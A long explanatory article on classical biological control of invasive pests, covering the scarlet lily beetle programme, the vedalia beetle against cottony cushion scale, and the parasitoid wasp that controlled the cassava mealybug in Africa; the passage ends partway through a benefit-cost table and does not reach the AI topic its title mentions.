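# Classical biological control: introducing natural enemies against invasive species, and what its record suggests for AI defenders

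## What classical biological control is and why it is expected to work

Classical biological control is the introduction of a foreign natural enemy so that it establishes permanently and suppresses a pest without further releases. A natural enemy is a predator, parasitoid, herbivore or pathogen that feeds on or infects another species. The released enemy is the agent, and the pest is the target. An agent has established when it survives and reproduces in the wild over generations. The target is usually an invasive species, one that people carried to a new region, often by accident, where it multiplied and did damage. The method became famous after 1888, when entomologists brought the vedalia beetle, an Australian ladybird, to California to control a scale insect on citrus trees.

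Most programmes look for a natural enemy in the pest's home range. Biologists call this pairing an old association because the enemy and the pest evolved together. In a new association, the two first met through human action. Definitions of classical biological control differ on whether new associations count. Milosavljević and Hoddle (2020), in *Advances in classical biological control to support IPM of perennial agricultural crops*, require co-evolution. *Bugs scaring bugs*, a review of how pests respond to the threat of their enemies, requires only that the enemy come from another region, often the pest's native one. The wider definition fits the history of the field better because it includes the myxoma virus, which Australians released against European rabbits and which came from a different rabbit species in the Americas.

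### The four kinds of agent

A predator, such as a ladybird, kills and eats many prey in its life. A parasitoid is an insect whose larva develops in or on a single host and kills it; most parasitoids are small wasps. The agent used against weeds is usually a plant-eater, commonly a beetle or a moth. Pathogens include viruses, bacteria and fungi, and their effects vary more. *Integrated Pest Management*, a review of crop protection, notes that infection can kill a pest, slow its growth or reduce its reproduction. Virulence is the harm a pathogen does to its host, often measured by the share of infected hosts that die.

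An agent's host range is the set of species it can feed on, infect or develop in. A specialist lives on one or a few related species, and a generalist eats many. Entomologists once preferred generalists because a generalist might control several pests and could live on native insects when the target was scarce (Kaufman and Wright 2017, *Assessing Probabilistic Risk Assessment Approaches for Insect Biological Control Introductions*). That ability to live on native insects is now the main objection to releasing a generalist. Harm to any species other than the target is called a non-target effect. It is direct if the agent attacks that species, and indirect if the harm passes through the food web, for example when a plentiful new agent becomes food for a local predator, which then eats more of another species.

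### Repeated release and conservation

The entomologist Paul DeBach defined biological control in 1964 as the action of natural enemies that keeps another organism's average abundance lower than it would be without them. This definition covers more than the classical form. *Addressing the Needs of Classical Biological Control Programs* (2016), a white paper by the Invasive Species Advisory Committee for US federal agencies, lists two other forms.

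In augmentative control, insectaries rear a natural enemy in bulk and growers release it repeatedly, without counting on it to last. Greenhouse growers do this with *Encarsia formosa*, a parasitoid wasp that attacks whitefly. *Insect Pest Control from Chemical to Biotechnological Approach* reports that growers worldwide use about 230 insect-eating species this way, though on only about 0.4% of cultivated land. Conservation control helps the enemies already present, for example by choosing pesticides that spare them or leaving weedy borders around a field.

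Which form makes sense can depend on where the pest is. The scarlet lily beetle (*Lilioceris lilii*, or lily leaf beetle) is native to Europe, so European growers already have its natural enemies around them. For Britain and the Netherlands, where the beetle does severe damage, Kenis, Haye and colleagues therefore proposed conservation in *Selection and Importation of European Parasitoids*. The wasps that kill the beetle spend the winter in the soil at the base of the stems, so gardeners could protect them by mulching lily beds in autumn instead of lifting the bulbs. The paper also considered augmentation, with spring releases of a tiny wasp that attacks the beetle's eggs. In North America, nobody had reported any natural enemy of the beetle, so the classical form was the obvious choice there.

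### The premise of enemy release

Introducing a natural enemy is expected to work because of enemy release, the idea that an invader thrives partly because it left its natural enemies behind. At home, predators, parasitoids and diseases kill part of every generation and keep the population down. A few individuals carried abroad in a crate of plants may arrive without any of these enemies. The native species around them still have their own, so the newcomer also gains an advantage over its competitors, as Kaufman and Wright point out. For each new target, the working premise of classical biological control is that the pest is abundant because its enemies are missing, so bringing over one or more of them should reduce its numbers again.

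### A programme from identification to evaluation

The campaign against the scarlet lily beetle in New England, which began in 1996, went through every step. Marianna Szűcs, an entomologist at Michigan State University, has now repeated the later steps in Michigan, where she released three species of parasitoid wasp in 2026.

The first job is to identify the pest and find out where it came from. This was easy with the lily beetle, which is bright red and lives from Siberia to Morocco. Entomologists found it near Montreal in 1945 and in Boston in 1992, and ClickOnDetroit's *This invasive beetle is spreading across Michigan* (2026) reports that it is still spreading there. Other pests are harder to identify because they belong to groups of species that differ only in their DNA, or have no scientific name yet. A mistake at this stage can lead researchers to search the wrong region for enemies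 of the wrong insect.

The next step is to search for enemies in the home range. The University of Rhode Island began searching in France in 1996 and two years later partnered with a Swiss centre of CABI, an international agricultural research organisation. The teams collected over 1,000 eggs, 30,000 larvae and 1,000 adult beetles across Europe and reared them in the laboratory, obtaining seven species of parasitoids and hyperparasitoids (parasitoids of other parasitoids). In Switzerland in 1999, parasitoids had attacked about 60% of full-grown larvae in commercial lily fields, 75% in gardens and 90% on wild lilies. *Diaparsis jucunda* dominated in central and southern Europe and *Lemophagus errabundus* in the west and north, while *Tetrastichus setifer* occurred everywhere.

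These regional differences matter because an agent must tolerate the climate of the release area. Hoddle, Warner and colleagues (2014), in *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests*, cite an analysis of parasitoids released in the United States against a whitefly. The species that established came from places whose climate matched the release area by about 75% on average, while those that failed averaged 67% or less. Some species with an 80% match also failed, so climate matching can at best help rule out species that are unlikely to establish.

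Candidates then go into quarantine, where staff confirm the species and remove any other organisms that came with them. Both *Lemophagus* species, for example, carry a hyperparasitoid, an enemy that a careless shipment could have introduced along with the wasps. But a small captive colony also inbreeds and adapts to cages. Hoddle and colleagues describe how researchers kept seventeen separate family lines of a wasp collected in Pakistan to control a citrus pest, then crossed them just before release to restore genetic variation.

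Host-range tests decide which candidates remain under consideration. Three of the wasps, when offered nine other leaf beetles and three ladybirds with no lily beetle present, attacked only the lily beetle's two closest European relatives. A fourth, *Lemophagus pulcher*, also developed in two more distant leaf beetles, and the wasp that attacks the eggs needs other hosts to complete its yearly cycle. That left *T. setifer*, *D. jucunda* and *L. errabundus*. North America has no native species in the lily beetle's genus, and Kenis and colleagues judged all three wasps suitable. However, the wasps were specific only to the genus, and people have since used another beetle from that genus to control a weed in the United States. Lake, Tewksbury and colleagues (2020), in *Potential for negative interactions between successful arthropod and weed biological control programs*, examined whether the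 lily beetle's wasps could attack that beetle. News reports that describe the wasps as harmless to other species are best read as referring to native species.

Releasing the agent then requires official permission. The International Plant Protection Convention (IPPC) has an international standard, *Guidelines for the export, shipment, import and release of biological control agents* (2025), that sets out the duties of exporters, importers and national authorities. IPPC members added a revision of the standard to the work programme in March 2026, and the IPPC's *Draft specification for ISPM* (2026) is in first consultation. Some countries, including the United States, can require host-range tests before they approve a release, and approval can take years. The journalist Matt Milkovich reported from a 2024 growers' meeting on an Asian wasp that attacks only the spotted wing drosophila, a fruit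 fly that ruins cherries and blueberries. Researchers had begun studying the wasp in quarantine about a decade before the meeting, and regulators approved its release in 2021. Approval was easier for Michigan's lily beetle project because Szűcs could build on the federal approvals for New England.

She planted lily beds at the university's research farm in 2022 as nurseries, and the beetles soon found them. In 2023 she travelled to Rhode Island for parasitised larvae but could not collect enough to start a programme. Michigan State University's *Szucs brings lily beetle biocontrol program to Michigan* explains that control had worked so well in some places that few beetle larvae remained. Michigan Public's *Three wasp species released in MI to control invasive scarlet lily beetle* (2026) reports that the wasps had to come from Europe instead and pass through quarantine. WKAR's *MSU researchers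 release parasitoid wasps to combat invasive beetles* puts the number released in 2026 at more than 4,400. Some went to the research farm and others to gardens where volunteers from the North American Lily Society had planted lilies and, as the project required, left them unsprayed for the beetles to eat.

Whether Michigan needs all three species is debatable. Hoddle and colleagues cite analyses in which a single agent usually provides most of the control, and they warn that agents can interfere with each other, especially if they attack the same life stage, as these three wasps do by attacking larvae. Kenis and colleagues still wanted at least two species, because the wasps prefer different climates and *T. setifer* is active later in the season than the others. The New England results slightly support using a single agent. *Establishment of parasitoids of the lily leaf beetle* (Tewksbury,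 Casagrande and colleagues, 2017) found *T. setifer* established in five states and Ontario, *D. jucunda* in four states and *L. errabundus* in two, and linked a substantial fall in beetle numbers to the establishment of *T. setifer*.

After a release, researchers return to look for the agent's offspring. They released *T. setifer* in Massachusetts in 1999 and in 2002 confirmed that it had established. By 2016 all three wasp species had spread at least 10 kilometres from their release sites.

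Measuring the effect on the pest is a separate and harder task. Some New England sites have parasitism rates of 70 to 90%. Michigan Public reports that the wasps clear up to 90% of the beetles, which looks like the parasitism rate misread as a drop in beetle numbers. Beetle numbers may not fall by as much as the parasitism rate, since some of the larvae that wasps kill would have died anyway. A convincing test needs a record of the damage before the agent arrived, and the plan in Michigan State University's *Graduate position in biological control of lily leaf beetles* (2024) included one.

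Szűcs expects nothing spectacular for at least five years and thinks 10 to 15 is more likely. That is reasonable because each of the three wasp species has one generation a year, so a decade gives them only ten generations to grow from a few thousand insects to a population large enough to matter across a state.

### What can follow a release

A released agent may fail to establish, establish without controlling the pest, or control it. The Michigan wasps have not yet been through a winter there, so whether they will establish is still unknown. Agents die out for many reasons besides climate, including local predators, too few or too inbred founders, and poor habitat. Others establish but have no visible effect on the pest.

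The last two outcomes are hard to separate. The Invasive Species Advisory Committee considers an agent useful if it lowers the pest's usual level or slows its spread, even where damage stays above what people will accept. Szűcs told Michigan Public that she wants to keep the beetle from reaching more states. Slowing its spread seems more likely than stopping it, because the beetle will keep moving during the years the wasps need to build up their numbers.

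Control means keeping the pest at a low density and seldom means eradicating it. In California, the ash whitefly stripped street trees of their leaves until entomologists released *Encarsia inaron*, a wasp specific to it. Within a year, the whitefly population in Riverside had fallen 10,000-fold. The programme cost $1.2 million, and economists put its benefits over the following decade at between $324 million and $412 million. The committee expects the wasp to keep suppressing the whitefly for decades, which it can do only if some whiteflies survive.

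As hosts become rare, a specialist finds fewer of them and leaves fewer offspring, which eases the pressure on the surviving pests. Ecologists use the term density dependence when a population's birth or death rate changes with how crowded it is. An agent that consumed every host would starve, and Szűcs notes that agents' numbers do sometimes crash in this way. If the pest then returned from elsewhere, it would again have no enemy.

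The permanence that makes the method cheap also means that people can rarely undo a release. "Once these biocontrol agents establish, we can just forget about them," Szűcs told WKAR, comparing them with insecticides that gardeners must apply every year. A gardener who regrets an insecticide can stop spraying, and a greenhouse grower can stop buying wasps, but an established agent breeds and spreads without anyone's help. If evidence of harm appears ten years later, nobody can recall the agent. The quarantine and the host-range tests therefore have to come before the release.

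US regulators approved *Diorhabda* leaf beetles for use against saltcedar, an invasive shrub, but only outside the range of the southwestern willow flycatcher, an endangered bird that nests in saltcedar. Two environmental groups sued in 2009, and the next year the Department of Agriculture ended its programme in 13 states and cancelled all permits to release the beetles or move them across state lines. But it had no authority over movement within a state, and in 2016 people in Colorado and Texas were still collecting the beetles and carrying them to new stands of saltcedar.

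## The vedalia beetle and the cottony cushion scale, from 1888

The vedalia beetle (*Rodolia cardinalis*, or *Novius cardinalis* to some recent authors) is a red and black ladybird at most 4 millimetres long. When entomologists released it in California, nobody had tested what it might eat besides the cottony cushion scale. *Feeding range studies of Rodolia cardinalis (Mulsant)* (Causton, Lincango and Poulsom, 2004) notes that protocols for such tests did not exist yet and that researchers gave little thought to harm to native insects. The beetle turned out to be a specialist, but the people who released it had little way of knowing that.

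### An Australian insect in the orange groves

The cottony cushion scale (*Icerya purchasi*) sucks sap from leaves and branches. It excretes a sugary waste called honeydew, on which black mould grows. An adult carries a white, fluted egg sac that usually holds 600 to 800 eggs. Nearly all adults are hermaphrodites that can fertilise their own eggs, so one individual can start a population.

The scale appeared on acacias in Menlo Park, south of San Francisco, around 1868 and reached Los Angeles in 1884. Smithsonian magazine's *The Bug That Saved California* describes how citrus growers washed their trees with whale oil, steamed them, burned infested limbs and set off gunpowder. The US Department of Agriculture sent two entomologists, Daniel Coquillett and Albert Koebele, who ran hundreds of pesticide experiments but found no mixture that wiped out the scale without harming the tree. UC Riverside's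 *Cottony-Cushion Scale*, a history based largely on DeBach's, reports that many growers abandoned or burned their orchards.

Charles Valentine Riley, the department's chief entomologist, suspected that the scale came from Australia, where it was harmless, and that parasitoids kept it rare there. He wanted to send someone to collect them, but Congress had barred the department from paying for foreign travel. The Los Angeles Times (1989) traces the ban to Riley's own frequent trips to Europe. Riley and his allies got around the ban by persuading the State Department to spend $2,000 to send an entomologist to an international exposition in Melbourne. Riley chose Koebele, who sailed on 25 August 1888.

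Koebele found only a few scales in four days of searching around Sydney and none in six days around Melbourne. In Adelaide he met Frazer Crawford, a local entomologist who had already discovered a parasitoid of the scale, the fly *Cryptochaetum iceryae*. The first scale Koebele examined there contained nine of the fly's pupae. On 15 October, in a garden in North Adelaide, he saw a ladybird eating a large scale. He wrote to Riley about it, but Riley replied that he expected much more from the fly.

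### From 514 beetles to a whole state

The insects spent about a month at sea. Koebele packed them with live scales and, after some trouble with mould, kept them in the ships' ice rooms. In one shipment, a gale threw the parcels off their shelf and falling ice crushed most of the insects. Coquillett received the survivors in Los Angeles and recorded the numbers in the U.S. Department of Agriculture's *Insect Life* in September 1889.

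| Received | Live beetles | Where Coquillett released them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 1888 | 28 | A tented orange tree at J. W. Wolfskill's, Los Angeles |
| 29 December 1888 | 44 | The same tree |
| 24 January 1889 | 57 | The same tree |
| 21 February 1889 | 35 | J. R. Dobbins's grove, San Gabriel |
| 20 March 1889 | 350 | One third at Dobbins's, the rest at the Chapmans' grove nearby |

The shipments totaled 514 beetles. The last and largest came from New Zealand, which vedalia had reached by accident. Koebele reported that the beetle had cleared nearly the whole district around Auckland of scale within about two years. So before anyone in California opened the tent, he had good evidence that the beetle could control the scale.

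By early April 1889 the beetles had eaten nearly every scale on Wolfskill's tented tree. Coquillett removed one side of the tent on 12 April and began sending colonies to other growers. By 12 June he had distributed 10,555 beetles to 208 of them, and nearly every colony became established. Beetles had also spread on their own to trees three quarters of a mile away. Dobbins, who had 3,200 trees, gave away 63,000 beetles in June and July, then posted a notice on 31 July that he had none left because the scale was gone. In October, Coquillett wrote to Riley that it was very difficult to find a living scale near Los Angeles.

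Most of this testimony comes from growers and the officials who ran the project. They described how the trees looked more often than they counted insects. Still, the scale collapsed in one grove after another within months of the beetles' arrival, which would be hard to explain by weather or chance. William Channing of Pasadena had given up his young navel orange trees as lost in the spring of 1889, but they bore two to three boxes of fruit each that season.

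The project cost about $1,500 excluding salaries and less than $5,000 in all. UC Riverside reports that Los Angeles County's orange shipments rose from 700 to 2,000 railway carloads in a year. The size of the recovery is uncertain, because Smithsonian magazine reports 400 carloads of citrus for the whole state in 1888, fewer than UC Riverside's starting figure for one county.

### The fly's share

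The fly reached California before the beetle. Crawford had sent some to W. G. Klee, the state's inspector of fruit pests, who released them near San Francisco in early 1888, months before Koebele sailed. Koebele then shipped about 12,000 more, all of which went under the tent at Wolfskill's. By 12 April 1889, few flies remained, and the beetles had left them hardly any scales to live in.

Historians disagree about which flies took hold. Hoddle credits Koebele's shipment in *Biological Control of Icerya purchasi with Rodolia cardinalis in the Galapagos*, but UC Riverside doubts that it survived and thinks Klee's release is the more likely source. *Vedalia Beetles and Cyanide* recounts that state and federal officials quarrelled at the time over credit for the whole success.

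The fly eventually became the scale's main enemy along the coast, including around Los Angeles, where vedalia had become famous. Vedalia dominates in the hot, dry interior, and both are common in between. Near Adelaide the two alternate by season, with the fly ahead in the cool months and the beetle from January to March. UC Riverside cites later research suggesting that the fly alone could have controlled the scale just as well in the citrus areas of 1890. Gutierrez, Ponti and colleagues (2025) credit the two insects jointly in *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses*. Both deserve credit for the control that followed over the next century, but the beetle was almost entirely responsible for the collapse of 1889. Nobody reported large numbers of flies in the groves where the scale disappeared.

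### Why the beetle worked so well

Vedalia eats little except the cottony cushion scale and its close relatives. Coquillett shut six larvae in a cage for a week with black scales, another citrus pest. The larvae left the scales alone and ate three of their own number. In a second cage, with a scale from a peach tree, larvae ate four of their own number. Because their diet was so narrow, the beetles put all their feeding and breeding into attacking the target. They also starved once they had succeeded, and by the autumn of 1889 some growers were trying to save enough scales to keep their beetles alive.

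The beetle's fast breeding also mattered. Hoddle gives 18 days for development from egg to adult at 25°C, and 8 to 12 generations a year against the scale's 3 or 4. The scale lays more eggs, 600 to 800 against the beetle's 150 to 190, and nearly all of its young can become egg-layers. If no young died and half the beetles were female, the beetle population could multiply 75-fold in a generation and the scale population 600-fold. But the beetle has nearly three generations in the time the scale has one, and in just two it could multiply 5,600-fold (75 × 75). Real populations grow far more slowly because most of the young die, but the comparison shows how a few hundred beetles could overtake millions of scales within a season.

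The scale is also easy to catch. Newly hatched scales, called crawlers, walk or drift on the wind, but older ones mostly stay where they feed. A female beetle lays her eggs under them, and the young larvae burrow into the scale's egg sac from below. Between them, larvae and adults eat every stage of the scale. Nobody in 1889 measured how well the beetles searched for new colonies, though their spread from tree to tree suggests they were good at it.

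Vedalia controls the scale less reliably in colder regions, where winter often kills off the beetle and people have to release it again.

### When insecticides killed the beetles

In the 1940s citrus growers began spraying DDT. It disrupted the beetle's control of the scale, which returned to damaging numbers. Hoddle lists further disruptions from organophosphates in the 1950s, carbamates in the 1970s, and neonicotinoids and insect growth regulators between 1997 and 2002.

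These outbreaks were not planned as experiments, but the scale's return when sprays killed the beetles is strong evidence that natural enemies had been keeping its numbers low for half a century. The events of 1889 could not show this, because the scale might have stayed rare for some other reason, such as a change in how growers kept their groves. The outbreaks are weaker evidence of how much vedalia itself contributed, since a spray that kills beetles may kill flies too.

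Researchers in South Australia tested the same idea deliberately by caging groups of scales on branches to keep natural enemies out. A significantly larger share of the young survived to adulthood in the cages than on exposed branches. The scale still reappears in California, where some growers pay up to a dollar per beetle when it does, according to Smithsonian magazine.

### The Galápagos release of 2002

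The scale reached the Galápagos by 1982 and had spread to 15 of the 18 largest islands by 1996. It fed on dozens of native plants, some endangered. An advisory committee concluded that insecticides could not solve the problem and identified vedalia as the best candidate. The islands had never had a biological control programme, and many of their insects live nowhere else. More than a century of use elsewhere had not shown that the beetle was safe, because hardly anyone had looked for harm. Scattered records, most of them unconfirmed, described it eating aphids and mealybugs.

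Causton and colleagues therefore tested a colony from Brisbane in a quarantine laboratory on the island of Santa Cruz. They used no-choice tests, in which a hungry insect gets only one possible prey. They offered 16 species to newly hatched larvae, 11 to older larvae, eight to adults that had already fed on the scale, and six to adults that had never fed. The beetles fed on only one of these species, *Margarodes similis*, a relative of the scale that lives underground, where a foraging vedalia would not meet it. No larva completed its development on any test species.

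The tests covered at most 35% of the native sap-sucking species that the researchers considered most at risk, and Causton and colleagues did not regard the adults' diet as settled. Vedalia had also displaced a native ladybird, *Rodolia amabilis*, from the cottony cushion scale in India. In the Galápagos, however, the researchers found little overlap between the diets of vedalia and native predators. Toxicity trials suggested that the beetles had minimal impact on birds, according to the Center for Invasive Species Research at UC Riverside.

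Between 2002 and 2005 the programme released 2,206 adult beetles on ten islands, and they reached others unaided. In *Post release evaluation of Rodolia cardinalis*, Hoddle, Crespo Ramírez and colleagues (2013) counted scales monthly from 2009 to 2011, spending one minute on each plant. At three sites with counts from before the release, scale density had fallen by roughly 60 to 98%. On white mangrove, never more than 8% of the plants had any scales, and the researchers found vedalia only twice in 26 months.

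Control was weaker on *Scaevola plumieri*, a sand dune shrub. Scale numbers there rose and fell ten- to a hundredfold, and five times a peak in beetles followed a peak in scales. On most dates about half of the shrubs had scales, but the shrubs were generally healthy. In towns, invasive ants that collect the scale's honeydew probably interfered with the beetles.

Comparing counts made about a decade apart cannot by itself rule out other causes, and the mangrove baseline was a single survey. The case for the beetle is stronger because scale numbers on heavily infested mangroves dropped within 12 weeks of its release in 2002, and researchers also used cages at the time to keep beetles away from some of the scales.

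The same team tested whether the beetles attack other species. They starved 43 wild-caught beetles for a day and released them one at a time into a walk-in cage of potted plants that held the scale and five other kinds of prey, including aphids, a mealybug and spider mites. In 22 hours of observation, the beetles attacked only the cottony cushion scale. Sticky traps also caught significantly more vedalia on plants with the scale than on plants the scale does not use.

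These results agree with the quarantine tests, and together they make widespread harm unlikely, but they could not reveal the slow decline of a rare native insect that nobody had tested or counted. *Ladybird Beetle Diversity in Natural and Human-Modified Habitats*, a survey of San Cristóbal island, recorded every native ladybird species previously reported there. That is reassuring, though most of those species were uncommon and the survey was not designed to measure vedalia's effect.

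### The ladybird imports that followed

Koebele introduced vedalia to Hawaii in 1890, and it was apparently the first insect deliberately brought there to control a pest (Swezey, 1922, *Records of Introduction of Beneficial Insects into the Hawaiian Islands*). More than fifty countries have since controlled the scale with vedalia or, less often, the fly.

The success also set off a rush to import other ladybirds, many of them poorly chosen, and few of them worked. On his first trip, Koebele had looked for enemies of a single pest and had watched vedalia eat it. He went back to Australia and New Zealand for California in 1891 with a much looser aim, which he described in his report of September 1892 as studying predators and parasites for use against the state's scale insects in general.

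Imports in 1892 included *Rodolia koebelei*, another Australian ladybird that eats the cottony cushion scale. Vedalia had already brought the scale under control across the state, so a second beetle with the same diet could contribute little. *R. koebelei* became established and survived for some years until vedalia displaced it. Koebele spent much of his later career hunting insects for Hawaii and never repeated his first success.

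Later programmes also struggled to match vedalia. Mills (2018), in *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control*, cites a count in which 74% of the natural enemies used against insects and other arthropods failed to give any control. Even the successes are less varied than their number suggests. Hall, Ehler and Bisabri-Ershadi analysed the record of introductions against arthropods in 1980. According to ScaleNet, a database on scale insects, they warned against generalising from the total number of complete successes because vedalia alone accounted for so many of them.

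## A parasitoid wasp against the cassava mealybug in Africa and Asia

The cassava mealybug (*Phenacoccus manihoti*) is a sap-sucking insect, at most 2.6 millimetres long, with a coat of white wax. It reached Africa from South America in the early 1970s on infested planting material. A parasitoid wasp, *Anagyrus lopezi*, later brought it under control across most of the continent. One imported species provided most of the control, as the vedalia beetle had in California, but this time researchers counted the pest for years and ran experiments to see what happened without the wasp.

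### Losses in a staple crop

Cassava is a hardy shrub that farmers grow for its starchy roots. The Portuguese brought it to Africa from South America in the 16th century, and it became the main staple of about 200 million people, many of them in very poor countries. *Biological Control of Cassava and Mango Mealybugs in Africa* (Neuenschwander, 2003) notes that about 200 species of insects and mites live on cassava in South America. Few African insects attacked it, partly because the plant contains latex and compounds that release cyanide.

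The mealybug first appeared in Congo and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo). It spread at 300 kilometres a year in West Africa, but the Rift Valley and areas with little cassava slowed it in the east. By 2000 it had infested the whole cassava belt as far as South Africa, though not Madagascar.

Mealybugs gather on the shoot tips and distort them. The plant stops growing leaves and storing starch, and in the next season it draws on the starch already in its roots. Farmers also lost the stems they needed as cuttings for the next crop, and many families lost the leaves they ate as a vegetable. Insecticides failed because the mealybugs sheltered inside the curled leaves.

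Early estimates put root losses at 80%. Within five years losses fell to about 40% in savannahs and highlands and about 20% in rainforest areas, as farmers chose less susceptible varieties and native predators, mainly ladybirds, began eating the mealybug. These figures are rough, and Neuenschwander acknowledges that nobody measured most of the damage. Alene, Neuenschwander and colleagues report in *The impact of IITA-led biological control of major pests* that after outbreaks in Ghana in 1983, the price of gari, a food made from cassava, rose ninefold, or 2.3-fold after adjusting for inflation. The mealybug was probably not the only cause, since PestNet's *Cassava mealybug* also links the famine that followed the pest's spread to drought.

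### The wrong mealybug

The International Institute of Tropical Agriculture (IITA), a research centre in Nigeria, led the search for natural enemies. The mealybug was new to science, and nobody knew which part of the Americas it came from. Explorers eventually searched from southern California to Paraguay.

In northern South America, researchers found what looked like the African mealybug on cassava and collected its parasitoids, but in tests these would not accept the African mealybug as a host. Taxonomists later described the northern insect as a separate species, *Phenacoccus herreni*. The search continued until 1981, when Bellotti, an entomologist at IITA's sister institute in Colombia, came across the species that had invaded Africa in Paraguay. Others later found it in neighbouring parts of Brazil and Bolivia, usually at low densities.

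The first parasitoid that emerged from it was *A. lopezi*, which older papers call *Epidinocarsis lopezi* or *Apoanagyrus lopezi*. Taxonomists had already described this wasp from northern Argentina without knowing its host. After host tests in quarantine in England, IITA received the wasps and first released them in Nigeria before the end of 1981. That was very fast, but governments were facing a food emergency and had asked for help.

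### From Nigeria to 26 countries

IITA tried elaborate rearing equipment before settling on a simple cage, a gauze-covered frame around a plastic column packed with coconut husks. A drip system watered the column, which held 150 cassava sticks. Staff reared over 1.6 million wasps and, with national programmes, released them at about 150 sites. They had developed a way to drop wasps from aeroplanes but rarely needed it, because the wasps spread so well on their own.

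*A. lopezi* established after nearly every release, sometimes from a few hundred insects weakened by the journey. It spread 20 to 25 kilometres per two-week generation. By the end of 1986 it lived in 16 countries, across more than 750,000 square kilometres, according to *Biological control of the cassava mealybug, Phenacoccus manihoti, by the exotic parasitoid* by Neuenschwander, Herren and colleagues (1988). Neuenschwander's *Control of the cassava mealybug in Africa* (1994) later put the total at 26 countries.

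Some of the releases were unnecessary. Neuenschwander (2010), in *Importance of biological control for tropical Africa*, writes that the programme made many of them to placate officials and that some sites were too close together to be useful. He recommends fewer releases of thousands of insects each.

The programme also released other enemies, with little result. A related wasp, *Anagyrus diversicornis*, failed to establish in any of 14 countries. It was worse than *A. lopezi* at finding mealybugs and could produce daughters from a narrower range of host sizes, whereas *A. lopezi* could produce them even from small hosts. Two imported ladybirds survived locally but contributed little.

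### Counts before and after

Two long-term studies in southwestern Nigeria began early enough to record the mealybug at high density. In the wasp's first season of release, average mealybug numbers reached 90 per shoot tip and stayed above 10 for seven months. Within two years the population had fallen to a low level, with irregular peaks about a tenth as high as before. In seven years of monthly counts, numbers never again rose so high or stayed high for so long.

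Surveys elsewhere found similar declines. In Malawi, mealybug numbers were on average seven times lower where the wasp had been present for at least two years, and in Zambia they fell 5.8-fold between 1986 and 1990. The number of years the wasp had been in an area predicted mealybug density better than rainfall or any other factor in the analysis.

We would expect this pattern if the wasp caused the decline, but changes by farmers and native predators could also explain it. Entomologists first recorded both the mealybug and the wasp in 1985 in Malawi and in 1984 in Zambia. Where the wasp had been present longest, farmers had therefore probably also had the most time to switch cassava varieties, and native predators the most time to adapt. Researchers needed experiments to separate these causes.

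### Keeping the wasps away

In an exclusion experiment, researchers keep natural enemies away from some pests and compare those pests with others that the enemies can reach. DDT spraying in California's citrus groves unintentionally removed a natural enemy in a similar way when it killed the vedalia beetles.

Neuenschwander, Schulthess and Madojemu (1986), in *Experimental evaluation of the efficiency of Epidinocarsis lopezi*, put mealybugs on cassava tips near Ibadan from November to March in 1983–84 and 1984–85. They covered some tips with closed mesh sleeves, which kept out most parasitoids, and others with sleeves open at the base, which let them in. They left other tips uncovered.

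After about two months, tips in open sleeves had 7.0 times fewer mealybugs than tips in closed sleeves in one experiment, and 2.3 times fewer in the other. Uncovered tips had 24.3 and 37.5 times fewer than tips in closed sleeves. Comparing open and closed sleeves is fairer because both shelter the mealybugs from weather, but it probably understates the effect of natural enemies, since even an open sleeve hinders wasps. The comparison with uncovered tips may overstate the effect because wind and rain could also remove mealybugs.

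In a second test, the team sprayed one infested field every week with carbaryl, an insecticide that kills wasps. Mealybug numbers there passed 200 per tip, while an unsprayed plot mostly had fewer than 10. Spraying also kills ladybirds, so this test could not measure how much of the control came from the wasp.

Cudjoe, Neuenschwander and Copland (1992), in *Experimental determination of the efficiency of indigenous and exotic natural enemies*, addressed that problem in Ghana. Over 52 days, tips in closed sleeves had on average 43 times as many mealybugs as tips in open sleeves. When the researchers put enemies inside some of the closed sleeves, *A. lopezi* cut mealybug numbers 3.9-fold and ladybird larvae only 1.4-fold. Both reductions were far smaller than the 43-fold difference, perhaps because more wasps and predators could keep arriving at an open sleeve.

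The experiments and long-term counts are strong evidence that the wasp caused most of the decline. IITA staff who worked on the programme produced much of this evidence, so independent repetition would have been valuable. But the result does not depend on one method, and it is further supported by the surge in mealybug numbers in farmers' fields when insecticide drifted in from neighbouring cotton.

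### Why low parasitism was enough

Early measurements of parasitism did not capture much of *A. lopezi*'s effect, which made the wasp look unpromising. It parasitised fewer than half of the mealybugs in field studies, and never more than 25% in the unsprayed plot near Ibadan.

One reason is that female wasps also stab young mealybugs and feed on them, which killed as many of the young as egg-laying did. Losses also accumulate over generations. If parasitism and feeding each killed a quarter of the mealybugs, half of every generation would survive, and after four generations there would be one sixteenth as many as without the wasp. A mealybug generation takes about 50 days, so this would take roughly seven months. Real populations are less regular, but a modest death rate can produce a large decline in this way.

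The wasps are also very good at finding mealybugs, partly by following the smell of cassava. Several times, farmers harvested a field soon after wasps were released there, and the few surviving wasps still found other fields, sometimes tens of kilometres away. The share of mealybugs parasitised rose with mealybug density up to about 10 per tip. Ecologists who model parasitoids and their hosts consider this form of density dependence important for lasting control.

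The same tendency to disperse may explain why control took two years, or four in the East African highlands, despite the wasp's short generations. Neuenschwander suggests that more wasps leave a newly colonised area than arrive, so the local population can build up only once the surrounding areas also have wasps.

African hyperparasitoids also attacked the new wasp, but it still controlled the mealybug. In newly colonised areas, the hyperparasitoids killed about half of the wasp's young, which alarmed local people. The rate fell to around 10% as mealybugs and wasps became scarcer.

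### Sandy soils and reports of failure

About 5% of fields still had unacceptable infestations after the wasp arrived. These fields were always on pure sand with no mulch, where cassava grew very poorly. When researchers mulched such soils, the plants had more water and nutrients and parasitism increased. Fertile soil also produces larger mealybugs. A higher proportion of the wasps that develop in larger mealybugs are female, and only females attack mealybugs.

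Parasitism fell sharply above 10 mealybugs per tip, because the wasps avoided leafless tips crowded with mealybugs that jerked when touched. The wasps may therefore struggle to regain control of a poor field that starts with a heavy infestation.

Local peaks in mealybug numbers led to repeated claims that the wasp had stopped working, but researchers in several countries checked at intervals for up to 15 years after release and found no general resurgence. *Towards estimating the economic cost of invasive alien species* (2021) leaves more doubt about whether the wasp still works. It estimates the mealybug's damage to African cassava at zero from published literature alone, but at $6.3 billion once survey answers are added. Because the higher estimate depends entirely on the survey, it is weak evidence that control has failed, and new field counts would be a better test.

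### What the programme was worth

Norgaard (1988), in *The Biological Control of Cassava Mealybug in Africa*, estimated benefits of $149 for every dollar spent. Zeddies, Schaab and colleagues (2001), in *Economics of biological control of cassava mealybug in Africa*, used data from many more countries to calculate four benefit-cost ratios, depending on how people replaced the lost cassava.

| Replacement for lost cassava | Benefits (US$ billion) | Benefits per dollar spent |
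|---|---|---|
| More cassava grown locally | 9.4 | 199 |
| Imported cassava | 20.2 | 430 |
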